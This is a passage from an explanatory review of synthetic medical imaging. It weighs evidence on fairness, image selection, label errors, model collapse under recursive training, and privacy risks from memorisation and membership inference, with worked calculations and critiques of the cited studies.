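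Moroianu and colleagues looked at smaller groups, such as Hispanic women or men aged 40 to 60. They also measured underdiagnosis, which is how often the model labels someone with a finding as "no finding". Pretraining on synthetic X-rays reduced the gap in underdiagnosis between groups by 19.3% on average. At the original hospital, the gap between groups defined by sex and race fell from 0.260 to 0.210.

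The AUROC gap improved less consistently. For the same groups at that hospital, it stayed at 0.149, and on PadChest it grew from 0.295 to 0.315 for groups defined by sex and age. However, nearly every group's AUROC rose, which is reassuring because a gap can also shrink when a model gets worse for the patients it had performed best on.

*Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (Rehman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports smaller disparities between groups. But a hospital still has to check fairness on its own patients. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that when developers stopped models from using demographic traits as shortcuts, the models became fairer on familiar data, but the improvement did not carry over to new settings.

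Synthetic images can also add only limited variety for patient groups with few real images. RoentGen-v2 produced 97,903 X-rays of Asian patients from a training set with 2,452 real ones, or about 40 for each. If only a few of the real X-rays showed a certain disease, the generator had little basis for showing how that disease varies among Asian patients.

### Choosing which images to add

Kumarasinghe and colleagues generated 275,472 synthetic skin lesions and asked which ones were worth using. They trained classifiers on 8,012 real photographs plus a selection of synthetic ones, then tested them on 1,512 other real photographs. They scored each of seven types of lesion with

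$$F_2=\frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. The formula gives recall more weight, because missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm. The final score is the average over the seven types:

| Training set | Average F₂ |
|---|---|
| 8,012 real photographs | 0.515 |
| The same, plus 8,012 synthetic ones chosen at random | 0.556 |
| The same, plus 8,012 from the generator setting with the best FID | 0.570 |
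| The same, plus 8,012 chosen by scores suited to each type of lesion | 0.584 to 0.587 |
| Real photographs plus 20,000 synthetic ones chosen at random | 0.555 |
| Real photographs plus 20,000 chosen by scores suited to each type | 0.586 |

Choosing better synthetic images raised the score, but adding two and a half times as many did not. The synthetic sets kept the real proportions of each lesion type, so the improvement did not come from a larger share of rare lesions.

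When the team trained classifiers on synthetic images alone, the best selection of images scored 0.511 on a validation set, compared with 0.542 for real photographs. Selecting images by FID rather than at random raised the score from 0.548 to 0.680 for vascular lesions and from 0.326 to 0.373 for melanoma. For dermatofibroma, the score fell from 0.156 to 0.137, a difference that could be chance. Rare diseases need extra images most, but a generator trained on only 92 examples may not have learned enough to supply useful ones.

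The advantage of careful selection over FID is statistically significant but small. Recognising about five more of the 35 vascular lesions in the test set would produce it. Each method was run 30 times with different selections of images but the same test patients, so the statistics don't show whether the result would hold for other patients. The advantage also disappeared with a second type of classifier, ResNet-50.

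The classifier in the main test was also fairly limited, because the team trained only its last layer and left the rest as it was after training on everyday photographs. Synthetic images tend to help weak models most, as in the virtual-staining experiments, so a fully trained network might gain less.

### Studies that found little or no benefit

*Does DCGAN-Based Synthetic Augmentation Improve Brain Tumor MRI Classification?* (2026) tested an older kind of GAN by adding 500 synthetic scans per class to a real training set while keeping the classifier and test set the same. Accuracy stayed at 96%, and the AUROC fell from 0.987 to 0.982. The synthetic scans were poor, with FIDs between 209 and 314, and a classifier that is already 96% accurate has little room to improve. The result is therefore stronger evidence about adding poor images to a good training set than about synthetic images in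 general.

*Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) reports mixed results with a better generator. Only one of three types of classifier clearly improved, by 1.02 percentage points, when the researchers filtered the synthetic scans and added one for each real scan. A second showed small gains that were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests, and the third did not improve.

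*Using Synthetic Images to Augment Small Medical Image Datasets* (2025) studied the outlining of structures in brain MRI. Models trained without generated images were among the best, and adding many generated patients sometimes made the outlines worse. These results fit the small median gain in Dice across the 160 studies.

### How a wrong label teaches a wrong rule

A developer usually labels a synthetic image with whatever the generator was asked to draw. If the generator leaves out the tumour, the training set contains a healthy-looking scan labelled "tumour". A flexible classifier with enough data learns, for each appearance $x$, the share of training images with that appearance that carry the label:

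$$\hat p(x)=\frac{n_r(x)\,r(x)+n_s(x)\,s(x)}{n_r(x)+n_s(x)}$$

Here $n_r(x)$ and $n_s(x)$ are the numbers of real and synthetic images that look like $x$, and $r(x)$ and $s(x)$ are the shares of each that are labelled "tumour".

A generator that makes errors does more harm when the ratio of synthetic to real images is higher. Suppose a hospital has 900 healthy brain scans and 100 with tumours. It adds 800 synthetic tumour scans to balance the two groups, but the generator has erased the tumour in a fifth of them. The training set now has 1,060 healthy-looking scans, 160 of them labelled "tumour", so the classifier learns that a healthy-looking brain has a 15% chance of containing one. With 4,000 synthetic scans and the same error rate, the figure would be 47%.

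Random label errors do limited damage. If a share $e$ of labels is flipped at random, a true probability $p$ becomes $e+(1-2e)p$. As long as $e$ is below one half, sicker-looking scans still score higher than healthier-looking ones, and a new cut-off can correct much of the problem. More data also helps, because random errors average out.

Consistent errors are worse because more data reinforces them. If a generator often draws the swelling around a tumour but not the tumour itself, the classifier learns that swelling means a tumour and raises false alarms for patients whose swelling has another cause. If the generator adds leaks to retinas labelled "healthy", the classifier learns to ignore leaks.

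A classifier can learn a bad rule even from correctly labelled images. In the brain example, every synthetic scan is labelled "tumour". If the generator leaves a faint texture on its images, the classifier can use the texture to recognise most of the tumours in the training set. That rule is useless for real patients, whose scans don't have the texture. Generating healthy scans as well as diseased ones removes this shortcut.

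Some of RoentGen-v2's images probably have wrong labels. Software that detects disease in X-rays reached an average AUROC of 0.88 on real images but 0.81 on the synthetic ones, which suggests that the requested disease was sometimes missing or unclear. Moroianu and colleagues filtered their images, but checked only whether the age, sex and race matched the description. The labels on the real X-rays came from software that reads radiology reports, so some of those were wrong too. Fine-tuning on real images may have undone part of the damage from bad synthetic labels, which could be another reason pretraining did better than mixing.

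Rare diseases make labelling harder. In *Synthetic artificial intelligence using generative adversarial network for retinal imaging* (2023), Wang, Lim and colleagues had only 83 photographs of advanced age-related macular degeneration (AMD) among 119,608 usable images. They fine-tuned a GAN on 67 of the 83, but grading software detected no advanced AMD in 1,000 of the GAN's images. An optometrist picked out 117 acceptable examples from 5,000 synthetic images, and the team added them to the training data. After a second round of selection, the software detected advanced AMD in 543 of 1,000 images.

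Human selection clearly changed what the generator produced, but the labels are doubtful. The optometrist had found about 23 acceptable cases per 1,000 images from the first generator, in which the software found none. On real photographs, the software's sensitivity and specificity were only 76%. If it was equally accurate on synthetic images, about 100 of the 543 images would not show advanced AMD.

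Experts can help by rejecting bad images before training or by giving feedback to correct the generator. Kumarasinghe and colleagues describe a study in which paediatric dermatologists reviewed synthetic skin images one by one. Training with only the approved images worked better than using real images alone or adding the unfiltered set. In another study they cite, synthetic images of skin disease were often medically wrong and made diagnosis worse. After the developers used expert feedback to correct the generator, accuracy improved by 9 to 14 percentage points.

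### How much real data is there already?

Synthetic images usually help most when real ones are scarce. *Diverse Image Generation with Diffusion Models and Cross Class Label Learning* (2025), a study of bowel polyps, found the largest gain with very few real images and smaller, uneven gains as their number grew.

But results from tiny datasets are easy to overrate. *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* reports that synthetic bone scans helped a model work at other hospitals. Without them, a model trained on one hospital's 181 real scans to detect signs of cancer spread had an AUROC of only 0.436 in internal tests and between 0.487 and 0.626 elsewhere, which is close to chance. Such a study can show that synthetic images improve a very weak model, but a hospital with so few scans should also try a model trained on real scans from elsewhere.

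Training on synthetic images alone can come close to training on real ones if there are enough synthetic images. In the fetal ultrasound study, four of the stronger networks lost 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points of accuracy when 30,000 synthetic images replaced the 9,923 real ones. With 60,000 synthetic images, they lost less than two points. *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples*, a study of leukaemia, replaced real microscope images with synthetic ones in steps of 10%, and performance stayed stable even when no real images were left. However, the classifiers were pretrained, so they did not have to learn everything from the synthetic images.

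A fair test of synthetic images should also compare them with ordinary augmentation, such as rotating images or changing their colours, and with more real data. Ordinary augmentation takes almost no effort and accounted for most of the apparent gain in the tissue experiment. That experiment also gives a rough idea of how many labelled images synthetic ones can replace. With one to ten labelled patches from each of two hospitals, the model with synthetic images matched an ordinary model that had 1,000. But the generator had also learned from 1.8 million unlabelled patches, and a third hospital supplied its usual number of labelled ones. The synthetic images saved pathologists a great deal of labelling, but the hospitals still had to collect the tissue.

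## What happens when models are trained on the output of earlier models?

Image generators get worse when each one is trained only on images made by the one before it. Rare findings fade first, and after enough rounds the images start to look alike. Researchers call this model collapse. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues found modest gains from augmentation, but these don't rule out collapse, because augmentation usually involves a single round with a generator trained on real scans.

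The main experiment on medical images found serious damage within four rounds of training, but it used no real scans after the first model. Other research suggests the damage is much smaller when developers keep the real scans, though rare findings may still suffer.

### How a rare finding disappears

Suppose that one chest X-ray in 1,000 shows a certain finding, and that a generator has learned this share perfectly. It produces 1,000 X-rays to train the next generator. The probability that none of them shows the finding is

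$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

If the next generator is trained only on those 1,000 images, it cannot learn the finding, and neither can any generator after it. If the finding does appear in the images, chance may have changed its share to two or three in 1,000, and the next round starts from that new share.

Let $f_n$ be the probability that the finding has gone after $n$ rounds. Each image that shows it leads, on average, to one such image in the next set, but the actual number varies by chance. This gives approximately

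$$f_n=e^{\,f_{n-1}-1},\qquad f_0=0$$

The probability of losing the one-in-1,000 finding is therefore 0.37 after one round, 0.53 after two, 0.63 after three and 0.69 after four. A finding present in 1% of the images would have only about a 2% chance of disappearing over four rounds. The one-in-1,000 finding would have the same 2% chance if each round used 10,000 images.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeated resampling of this kind eventually leaves only one sort of item. It distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which the model's output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less.

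They also proved a version for data that follow a bell curve. If each generation estimates the average and spread from a fixed number of samples drawn from the previous generation's curve, the spread eventually shrinks to zero. This can take a very long time. For a single measurement and 5,000 samples per generation, the variance typically shrinks by only about 0.02% each generation.

Real generators can collapse much faster because they also make errors that larger samples don't remove. Shumailov and colleagues describe two kinds. A network may be too simple to represent the data, or its training may fail to find the best fit the network could achieve. The next model then learns these errors as if they were features of the real data.

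### Four generations of synthetic chest X-rays

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested model collapse on medical images in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained a diffusion model on 5,534 real chest X-rays, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. It generated 5,534 synthetic X-rays, which became the entire training set for the next model, and the team repeated this through four generations. The team did not specify which disease or type of patient the models should generate, so each model had to learn how common these were from its training images.

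The FID worsened from 22.9 in the first generation to 51.3 in the second, 78.8 in the third and 115.9 in the fourth. He and colleagues give 98.2 for the fourth generation elsewhere in the paper, so the exact figure is uncertain, but either would be a large increase.

They used classification software to count the findings in each generation. An enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs (effusion) and partly collapsed lung each appeared in more than half of the real X-rays, and their shares stayed fairly stable. Pneumonia and consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, had become much less common by the fourth generation. The paper's abstract lists effusions among the findings that vanish from AI-generated content, but they did not vanish from these images.

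The synthetic patients also became more alike. The share of men rose from 53% to 70%, and ages clustered around 60.

Chance cannot explain the rise in the share of men. With 5,534 images per round, random sampling would typically shift that share by about 0.7 percentage points in one round and 1.3 points over four, but it rose by more than 16 points. Pneumonia and consolidation were probably also too common to fade so quickly through sampling alone. The generators must therefore have produced certain kinds of image too often, and this bias seems to have grown with each generation. This fits the theoretical finding in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) that biased estimation speeds up collapse. He and colleagues generated their images with DDIM, which can increase hallucinations, so this may have made the bias worse.

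Some of the apparent change may come from measurement error. Synthetic X-rays have no patient records, so software presumably had to estimate sex and age from the images, and blurred anatomy may have made those estimates less accurate. The software that counted diseases was trained on real X-rays, so it may have missed faint signs of pneumonia in degraded images, although such images would be poor training examples anyway.

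A category can also be damaged while its count stays stable. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained generators on small pictures of clothing for six rounds. Between rounds, they deliberately distorted some of the synthetic pictures and added some new real ones. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the final pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Pictures of other items had changed enough for the classifier to label them as bags, which kept the count up. Something similar could have happened in the X-ray experiment, where the number of enlarged hearts stayed stable.

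### Classifiers trained on synthetic X-rays

He and colleagues also trained diagnostic classifiers on either 5,000 real or 5,000 synthetic X-rays and tested them on 500 real ones. The classifiers trained on synthetic images did worse on most conditions. Their AUROC was 0.13 lower for lung lesions and 0.08 lower for both effusions and fractures.

The result for any one disease is uncertain because the test set was small. If 25 of the 500 patients had a lung lesion, an AUROC of about 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.06. The decline across most conditions is more convincing, and it agrees with other studies of training on synthetic data alone.

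In a second test, the team compared training a classifier on 1,000 real X-rays with training it on the same 1,000 plus 4,000 synthetic ones. The larger set gave no consistent improvement, with slightly better results for some conditions and worse results for others. The generator had learned from 5,534 real X-rays, more than five times as many as the classifier received, so its images could have added some information, but evidently not enough to help reliably.

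This is weak evidence against synthetic X-rays in general, because the generator was small and its images had a low resolution. RoentGen-v2 learned from far more X-rays, and its images did improve classifiers. He and colleagues also don't explain how they labelled the synthetic X-rays. Their generator took no disease instructions, so it could not have supplied the labels. They don't state which generation the images came from either. If it was the first, the tests show the limits of ordinary synthetic data and not the effects of repeated training.

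### A separate experiment with written reports

He and colleagues trained a model to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays. The X-rays were real throughout, but each new model learned from the reports that the previous model had written.

By the fourth generation, the share of unique reports had fallen from 96.2% to 0.9%, and the vocabulary had shrunk from 8,186 words to 94. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The collapse happened even with real images because the models learned to imitate bad descriptions of them.

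Some of the other results in this experiment contradict each other. He and colleagues report a 55% fall in an overall safety score in one part of the paper and a 70% fall in another. They also report both that detection of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest cavity, dropped from 82% to 30% and that it rose from 34.2% to 95.2%. Neither result is usable without an explanation of these discrepancies. The false-reassurance figures are consistent throughout the paper, but it is unclear whether they are a share of all reports or only of reports on patients with serious abnormalities.

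### What if developers keep the real scans?

The chain in He and colleagues' study depends on each generation's data completely replacing the last, though they acknowledge that contamination may be more gradual in practice. A hospital normally keeps its old X-rays and takes new ones every day, so a developer would have little reason to train only on the latest synthetic set.

Complete replacement could still happen when data pass between organisations. Suppose a hospital protects its patients' privacy by releasing synthetic X-rays instead of real ones. A university trains a generator on that release and publishes a new collection, which a company uses to train a third generator. Neither the university nor the company has ever had the real X-rays. In He and colleagues' chain, the FID had already more than doubled by the second generation, so even two or three such steps could be harmful. The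 review *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis* puts the main risk at more than three rounds, which may be too optimistic for weak generators.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of training each new model. One replaced the earlier data with new synthetic data, while the other used the original data and all the synthetic data generated so far. To explain why the results differed, they analysed linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data.

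If each model learns only from the latest synthetic batch, every round adds the same amount of squared error. If the data accumulate, the training set in round $i$ consists of $i$ equal batches. The newest batch then has a weight of only $1/i$, and its errors add only $1/i^2$ as much squared error. With $E_1$ as the error of the first model, which learned from real data, the error of the $n$th model is

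$$E_n^{\text{replace}}=n\,E_1,\qquad E_n^{\text{accumulate}}\le E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1\approx 1.64\,E_1$$

They also considered synthetic-only training sets that grow by one batch each round. The added error then shrinks as $1/i$, so the total grows slowly but without limit:

| What each later model learns from | Error of the 4th model | Error of the 100th model |
|---|---|---|
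| Latest synthetic batch only | 4 × the first | 100 × the first |
| Synthetic data only, in growing amounts | about 2.1 × | about 5.2 × |
| Original data and all synthetic batches | at most 1.4 × | at most 1.6 × |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) also concludes that developers can avoid collapse by keeping all the data, even if they don't know which items are real.

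Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Language models trained on accumulated stories did not get worse. A diffusion model that generated the shapes of drug molecules kept roughly the same error for eight rounds with accumulation but got worse with replacement.

The results for images were less reassuring. The team trained variational autoencoders, an older type of generator, on about 200,000 photographs of faces. With replacement, the models eventually produced essentially the same face every time. Accumulation greatly slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as sex, but the models no longer seemed to produce minor details such as glasses. A medical generator might lose small lesions in the same way. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a different generator deteriorated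 quickly even with accumulation. That generator was trained on a much smaller image collection, and many medical collections are also small.

Adding synthetic scans to real ones instead of replacing them keeps a rare finding in the training set, but can make it rarer. Suppose a developer has 1,000 real scans, one of which shows the finding, and adds 1,000 synthetic scans in each of four rounds. If none of the synthetic scans shows the finding, its share falls from one scan in 1,000 to one in 5,000. A later developer could offset this by giving the real scans more weight in training, but only if the real scans are labeled as real.

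*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by contrast, argues that mixing real and synthetic data generally fails to prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. One of its main comparisons holds the training set at 500 examples, so each synthetic example replaces a real one. It also counts a lasting loss of accuracy compared with real data as collapse, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term in their theory for errors that grow without limit. Both results can therefore be correct, because keeping the real data can stop errors from growing indefinitely and still leave a model worse than one trained on the same number of examples, all real.

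*Position* (2025), a paper about the different meanings of "model collapse", argues that a fixed minimum share of real data is enough to prevent collapse under some conditions but is not always necessary. When synthetic batches accumulate, the real share of the training set approaches zero, yet in theory the error remains limited.

Hospitals are usually in a better position than either theory assumes, because they keep collecting new scans, which can reintroduce a finding that the generator has lost. In the one-in-1,000 example, adding 250 new real images to each round's training set would give a 22% chance of including the finding in any given round. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives a weight for the new real data above which collapse does not occur. In a language-model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original text in each round and found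 only a minor loss of performance. They also trained those models for twice as long as the models without real text, so the longer training may explain part of the result.

### Mixing, volume and filtering

He and colleagues tested three ways to slow the damage. The simplest was to include real images in each training set. They measured the error in the patients' ages by the Wasserstein distance, the average number of years the ages in one set would have to change to match those in the other. After four generations, the error was 10.3 years with synthetic images alone, 10.5 with 25% real images, 8.6 with 50% and 7.6 with 75%.

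These improvements are smaller than one would expect if the error came mainly from repeated training. Suppose that each generator adds the same bias $b$ and inherits the previous bias in proportion to the synthetic share of its training set. With a real share $r$, the bias after $n$ rounds is

$$d_n=b\,\frac{1-(1-r)^n}{r}$$

With no real data, the bias is $nb$, so an error of 10.3 years after four rounds implies about 2.6 years per round. With 75% real data, the formula predicts an error of about 3.4 years, less than half the error He and colleagues measured. Each generator may add more bias than this simple model assumes, or the software that estimated age may have misjudged age in synthetic images from the start. More real data would not fix either problem.

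The share of men improved more, but less evenly across the mixtures. It fell from 69.5% without real images to 52.6% with half real images, close to the original 53.2%. He and colleagues suggest that at least 50% to 75% of the data may need to be real, and that the threshold probably depends on the setting. That is reasonable advice for a similar small generator, but their age results show no clear threshold.

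Their second approach was to generate more images. One chain used 500 synthetic X-rays in every generation, while another increased the number to 2,500 by the fourth. The FID was about 192 in the first chain and 172 in the second, and the share of men reached 74.2% in both. In the linear theory, growing synthetic sets would roughly halve the error after four rounds. The much smaller benefit here is further evidence that most of the damage came from the generators' own biases, which extra images reproduce.

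The third approach filtered the synthetic images before mixing them with real ones. The software scored each image by its contrast, its edges and the features it produced in a recognition network, then removed the worst quarter. With 25% real data, filtering improved the fourth generation's FID by 40%, to nearly that of an unfiltered mixture with 50% real data.

Filtering probably helps, but FID overstates the benefit because the filter selected images using the same network features that FID uses to score them. The filter may also remove images that look unusual because they show a rare disease. A better test would count rare findings before and after filtering and have a radiologist check them.

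*Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025) proposes filtering images by the diffusion model's internal representations instead. People are slower at selecting images but can look for the disease itself. The optometrist's selections of advanced macular degeneration suggest that training a model on its own output can make a rare finding more common or erase it, depending on who or what chooses the images.

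### How much synthetic imaging is already in the archives?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many synthetic images clinical archives contain, so the danger of accidental collapse in medical imaging is still mostly theoretical. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that collapse typically appears within a few generations if each round of training has too little fresh real data, but nobody seems to know how close any medical archive is to that point.

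Public collections of synthetic scans are already large. SynthCheX-75K-v2 contains 75,649 chest X-rays, and the RoentGen-v2 team generated more than half a million. The publishers describe these images as synthetic, so a careful developer can exclude them. The risk begins when someone merges collections without recording where each image came from.

Scanning an archive with detection software would not give a reliable count of synthetic images. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) built a detector and set its threshold using real X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It caught 93.5% of 5,000 SynthCheX images and wrongly flagged 4.8% of other real NIH X-rays, but it wrongly flagged 59.4% of real X-rays from Indiana University.

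Suppose that an archive of 100,000 X-rays contains 1,000 synthetic ones. Even with the lower error rate, the detector would flag about 935 synthetic images and 4,750 real ones. An auditor could correct the total for false alarms with

$$\text{synthetic share}=\frac{F-a}{c-a}$$

where $F$ is the share of images flagged, $c$ is the share of synthetic images that the detector catches, and $a$ is its false-alarm rate. But if the auditor assumed a false-alarm rate of 4.8% when the true rate was 5.8%, the estimate would be 2.1% instead of 1%. An auditor who applied the NIH rate to the Indiana X-rays would conclude that most of the collection was fake. Records of each image's origin would be much more useful.

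Faults can spread through medical datasets without anyone noticing. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) checked three popular public collections of brain-tumour MRI scans for duplicate images, patients who appear in more than one part of the data, and clues that reveal a scan's source. It found that such contamination is invisible without specific tests and affects everyone who uses the official data splits. The audit did not look for synthetic images, but an unlabelled synthetic scan could spread in the same way.

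Some synthetic images probably enter hospital archives through ordinary care. Clinics that plan radiotherapy from synthetic CT presumably store those images with the treatment plan, and a researcher who later collects every "CT" in the archive could include them by mistake. Each is based on a real scan of the patient, which limits how far it can differ from real anatomy, but a new generator could still learn errors such as missing air pockets or blurred bone edges.

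Written reports may contaminate imaging data sooner than synthetic scans do. He and colleagues cite figures showing that 31.5% of US hospitals had already put generative AI into clinical workflows, mostly for text so far. Developers often use software to label real X-rays from the radiologists' reports. If an AI system wrote the report and left out a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the X-ray could enter the next training set labelled as healthy.

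## Do synthetic images protect patients' privacy?

A hospital can share synthetic scans without exposing patients only if the generator makes new images. Some generators instead reproduce scans from their training set nearly unchanged, which researchers call memorisation, and a hospital that shares one of these images releases a real patient's scan. Many developers argue that sharing synthetic scans protects privacy because they depict nobody. Wu and colleagues make this case for FFA Sora, and they offer its generated videos on request while keeping the real angiograms confidential.

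A generator can also expose private information about patients without copying their scans. In membership inference, someone who already has a person's scan works out whether the generator was trained on it, which may be possible even if the generator never reproduces that scan. If all the training scans came from patients with one type of cancer, learning that the person's scan was among them reveals their diagnosis.

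A scan can still identify a patient by their anatomy after the name is removed. Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, cite a study that matched brain MRI scans to the right person with 100% accuracy. Retinas are also distinctive. *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (2026) notes that an attacker would need a second collection of retinal images with names attached, and considers it highly unlikely that they would get one because clinics rarely release them. That reassurance applies less to a dishonest employee at a clinic that has such a collection.

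### How often do generators copy their training scans?

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted more than a thousand training images from diffusion models, including photographs of individual people, as Kumarasinghe and colleagues recount. The main medical study is *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, by Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2025. They trained latent diffusion models on four collections of scans and had each model generate as many scans as it had trained on.

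A pixel-by-pixel comparison can miss a copy that the generator has slightly rotated. Dar and colleagues therefore trained a network to give nearly the same numerical description to a scan and to versions of it that were rotated, flipped or changed in contrast. For each training scan, they found the synthetic scan with the most similar description and called it a copy if the similarity passed a threshold. They set the threshold so that only 5% of training scans had a match that close among real scans kept out of training.

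The table gives the results for the better of their two diffusion designs. The last column is for models trained with ordinary augmentation, meaning random flips and small rotations:

| Scans | Number in training | Training scans memorised | Synthetic scans that were copies | Memorised with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT of the heart's arteries | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% | 36.0% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% | 27.1% |
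| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 6.3% |
| X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% | 5.6% |

Across both designs, the models memorised 37.2% of training scans on average, and 68.7% of the synthetic scans were copies.

Some of these are false alarms. When Dar and colleagues ran the test on real scans that the models had not been trained on, it flagged 2.2% of the brain scans and 5.9% of the X-rays. These rates are far too low to explain the main results. But the X-ray rate is about the same as the 5.6% that remained after augmentation, so augmentation may have removed most of the detectable copying in X-rays.

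Many of the copies were also inexact. Two experts graded 25 copies of the heart scans. The first judged 16 to be exact apart from changes such as rotation or brightness, and the second judged 22 to be. Of 50 X-ray copies, the first judged only 6 to be exact and the second 13, and each rejected 6 altogether. Most of the rest lacked small vessels or foreign objects. A missing vessel may not protect the patient if the rest of the anatomy still matches.

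Longer training increased copying in every collection. FID levelled off or fluctuated while copying kept rising, so a developer who watches only FID could train well past the point where copying becomes common.

Increasing the training set from 5,000 to 20,000 X-rays, with each used equally often, reduced the share the model memorised from 54% to 18%, but the number rose from about 2,700 to about 3,500. When the team instead kept the total amount of training fixed, so that the model processed each of the 20,000 X-rays fewer times, the share fell to 5.7%.

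*A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026) found that diffusion models trained on small benchmark images stopped copying and began to produce new images when the training set reached around 5,000 images. That can't be a general safety limit, since Dar and colleagues found heavy copying with 10,000 training images. The limit probably depends on the size of the model and the length of training.

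### Repeated patients and rare diseases

A generator is also more likely to memorise an image that appears several times in its training set. In hospital data, the repeats may be follow-up scans. In *RELICT-NI*, Aydin, Koch and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on 774 head CT scans of 387 patients with bleeding in the brain, each scanned twice within 24 hours. Two senior raters compared 50 synthetic scans with the closest training scans and judged 45 of the synthetic scans to be replicas.

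The team then automated the check by measuring whether a synthetic scan $\hat x$ was unusually close to one training scan:

$$r=\frac{d(\hat x,x_1)}{\tfrac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}d(\hat x,x_i)}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_{50}$ are the 50 closest training scans, in order, and $d$ is the difference between two scans' numerical descriptions. A new brain should be about equally far from its nearest neighbours, so $r$ should be fairly close to 1, whereas a copy has an $r$ near 0. With a cut-off of 0.25, the software flagged 905 of another 1,000 synthetic scans.

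The raters found only 5 replicas among 50 images of brain arteries from a GAN trained on 1,782 scans. This doesn't prove that GANs are safer, because the training set was larger and the type of scan was different. Dar and colleagues made a fairer comparison using X-rays. Their GAN, trained on the same data as the diffusion model, produced no apparent copies, and its images were nearly as good. But on three-dimensional scans, their GAN could not make realistic images.

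Patients with unusual scans face a higher risk because a generator is more likely to reproduce them. Scardace and colleagues report that models memorise images from rare classes more readily than those from common ones. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* found that its synthetic tumours resembled training examples more closely than its healthy anatomy did. Developers often want synthetic data for rare diseases, where this risk is highest.

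Small training sets don't always lead to copying. *CRAFT* (2026), which adapts an existing generator to medical images, found no near-exact copies in three collections, one of which had only 454 retinal photographs. Its main criterion was a structural similarity (SSIM) score above 0.95, which would miss many of the inexact copies that Dar and colleagues counted. A second check, which is more convincing, found that the generated images were about as close to the training images as to real images kept out of training. If the model had memorised its training images, its output would have been closer to them.

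### Can an attacker tell who was in the training set?

An attacker can measure how close a person's scan is to the nearest synthetic image. A very close match suggests that the scan was in the generator's training set. *Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task* (Andrei, Constantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on lung CT that tested several such attacks.

In one part of a competition, teams had to say which of 2,140 real images had helped to train a GAN. Every entry was right between 46% and 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. One team had scored almost perfectly on the development data, so its method had probably learned quirks of that data. The result suggests that it is hard to identify this GAN's training images, though a better attack might still succeed.

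In another part, teams submitted their own generators. One used flow matching, the diffusion-related method that EchoFlow also uses. The organisers' attack separated this generator's training images from other patients' images with an AUROC of 0.80, so its synthetic images revealed a good deal about who was in the training set.

The organisers also report that nearly all the realistic generators leaked the identities of almost every patient, but their test can't show this. It assigned each of 5,000 synthetic images to the most similar of 149 training patients, then counted how many patients received at least one image. If the assignments were purely random, each patient would receive about 34 images, and the chance that any given patient received none would be

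$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{149}\right)^{5000}\approx 2\times10^{-15}$$

One would therefore expect a score near 100% from varied images that reveal nothing about the patients. The organisers should have run the same test with patients who were not in the training set.

Average results can also hide a serious risk to a few people. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured the risk of membership inference for individual patients in diagnostic models. Their attack compares the model's confidence about a scan with the confidence of a model not trained on it. The attack failed for many patients but could link some to the training data with nearly 100% certainty, according to MCML (2026), a research centre in Munich. Patients from under-represented groups were at greater risk.

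Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* reports that Knolle plans to study generative models next. The pattern may well be similar, since generators also memorise rare cases more readily. An average AUROC could therefore understate the privacy risk to patients with unusual scans.

### FFA Sora's retrieval test

Wu and colleagues tested how well FFA Sora protects patients' privacy. FFA Sora made each video from a real patient's report, and software then searched a set of real videos for that patient's angiogram. They measured recall at $K$, the share of searches in which the right angiogram was among the $K$ closest matches. They treat low recall as evidence of privacy and call the performance excellent.

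Picking videos at random from a set of $N$ would give a recall of $K/N$. Wu and colleagues don't state how many videos they searched, so the table gives chance levels for the 387 test videos and for all 3,625 videos in the study:

| $K$ | Reported recall | Chance, 387 videos | Chance, 3,625 videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

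If the search covered only the test videos, which seems more likely, a generated video is barely more similar to its own patient's angiogram than to another patient's. If it covered all the videos, a recall of 0.16 is nearly 12 times the chance level, and the generated videos contain information that helps identify the patient.

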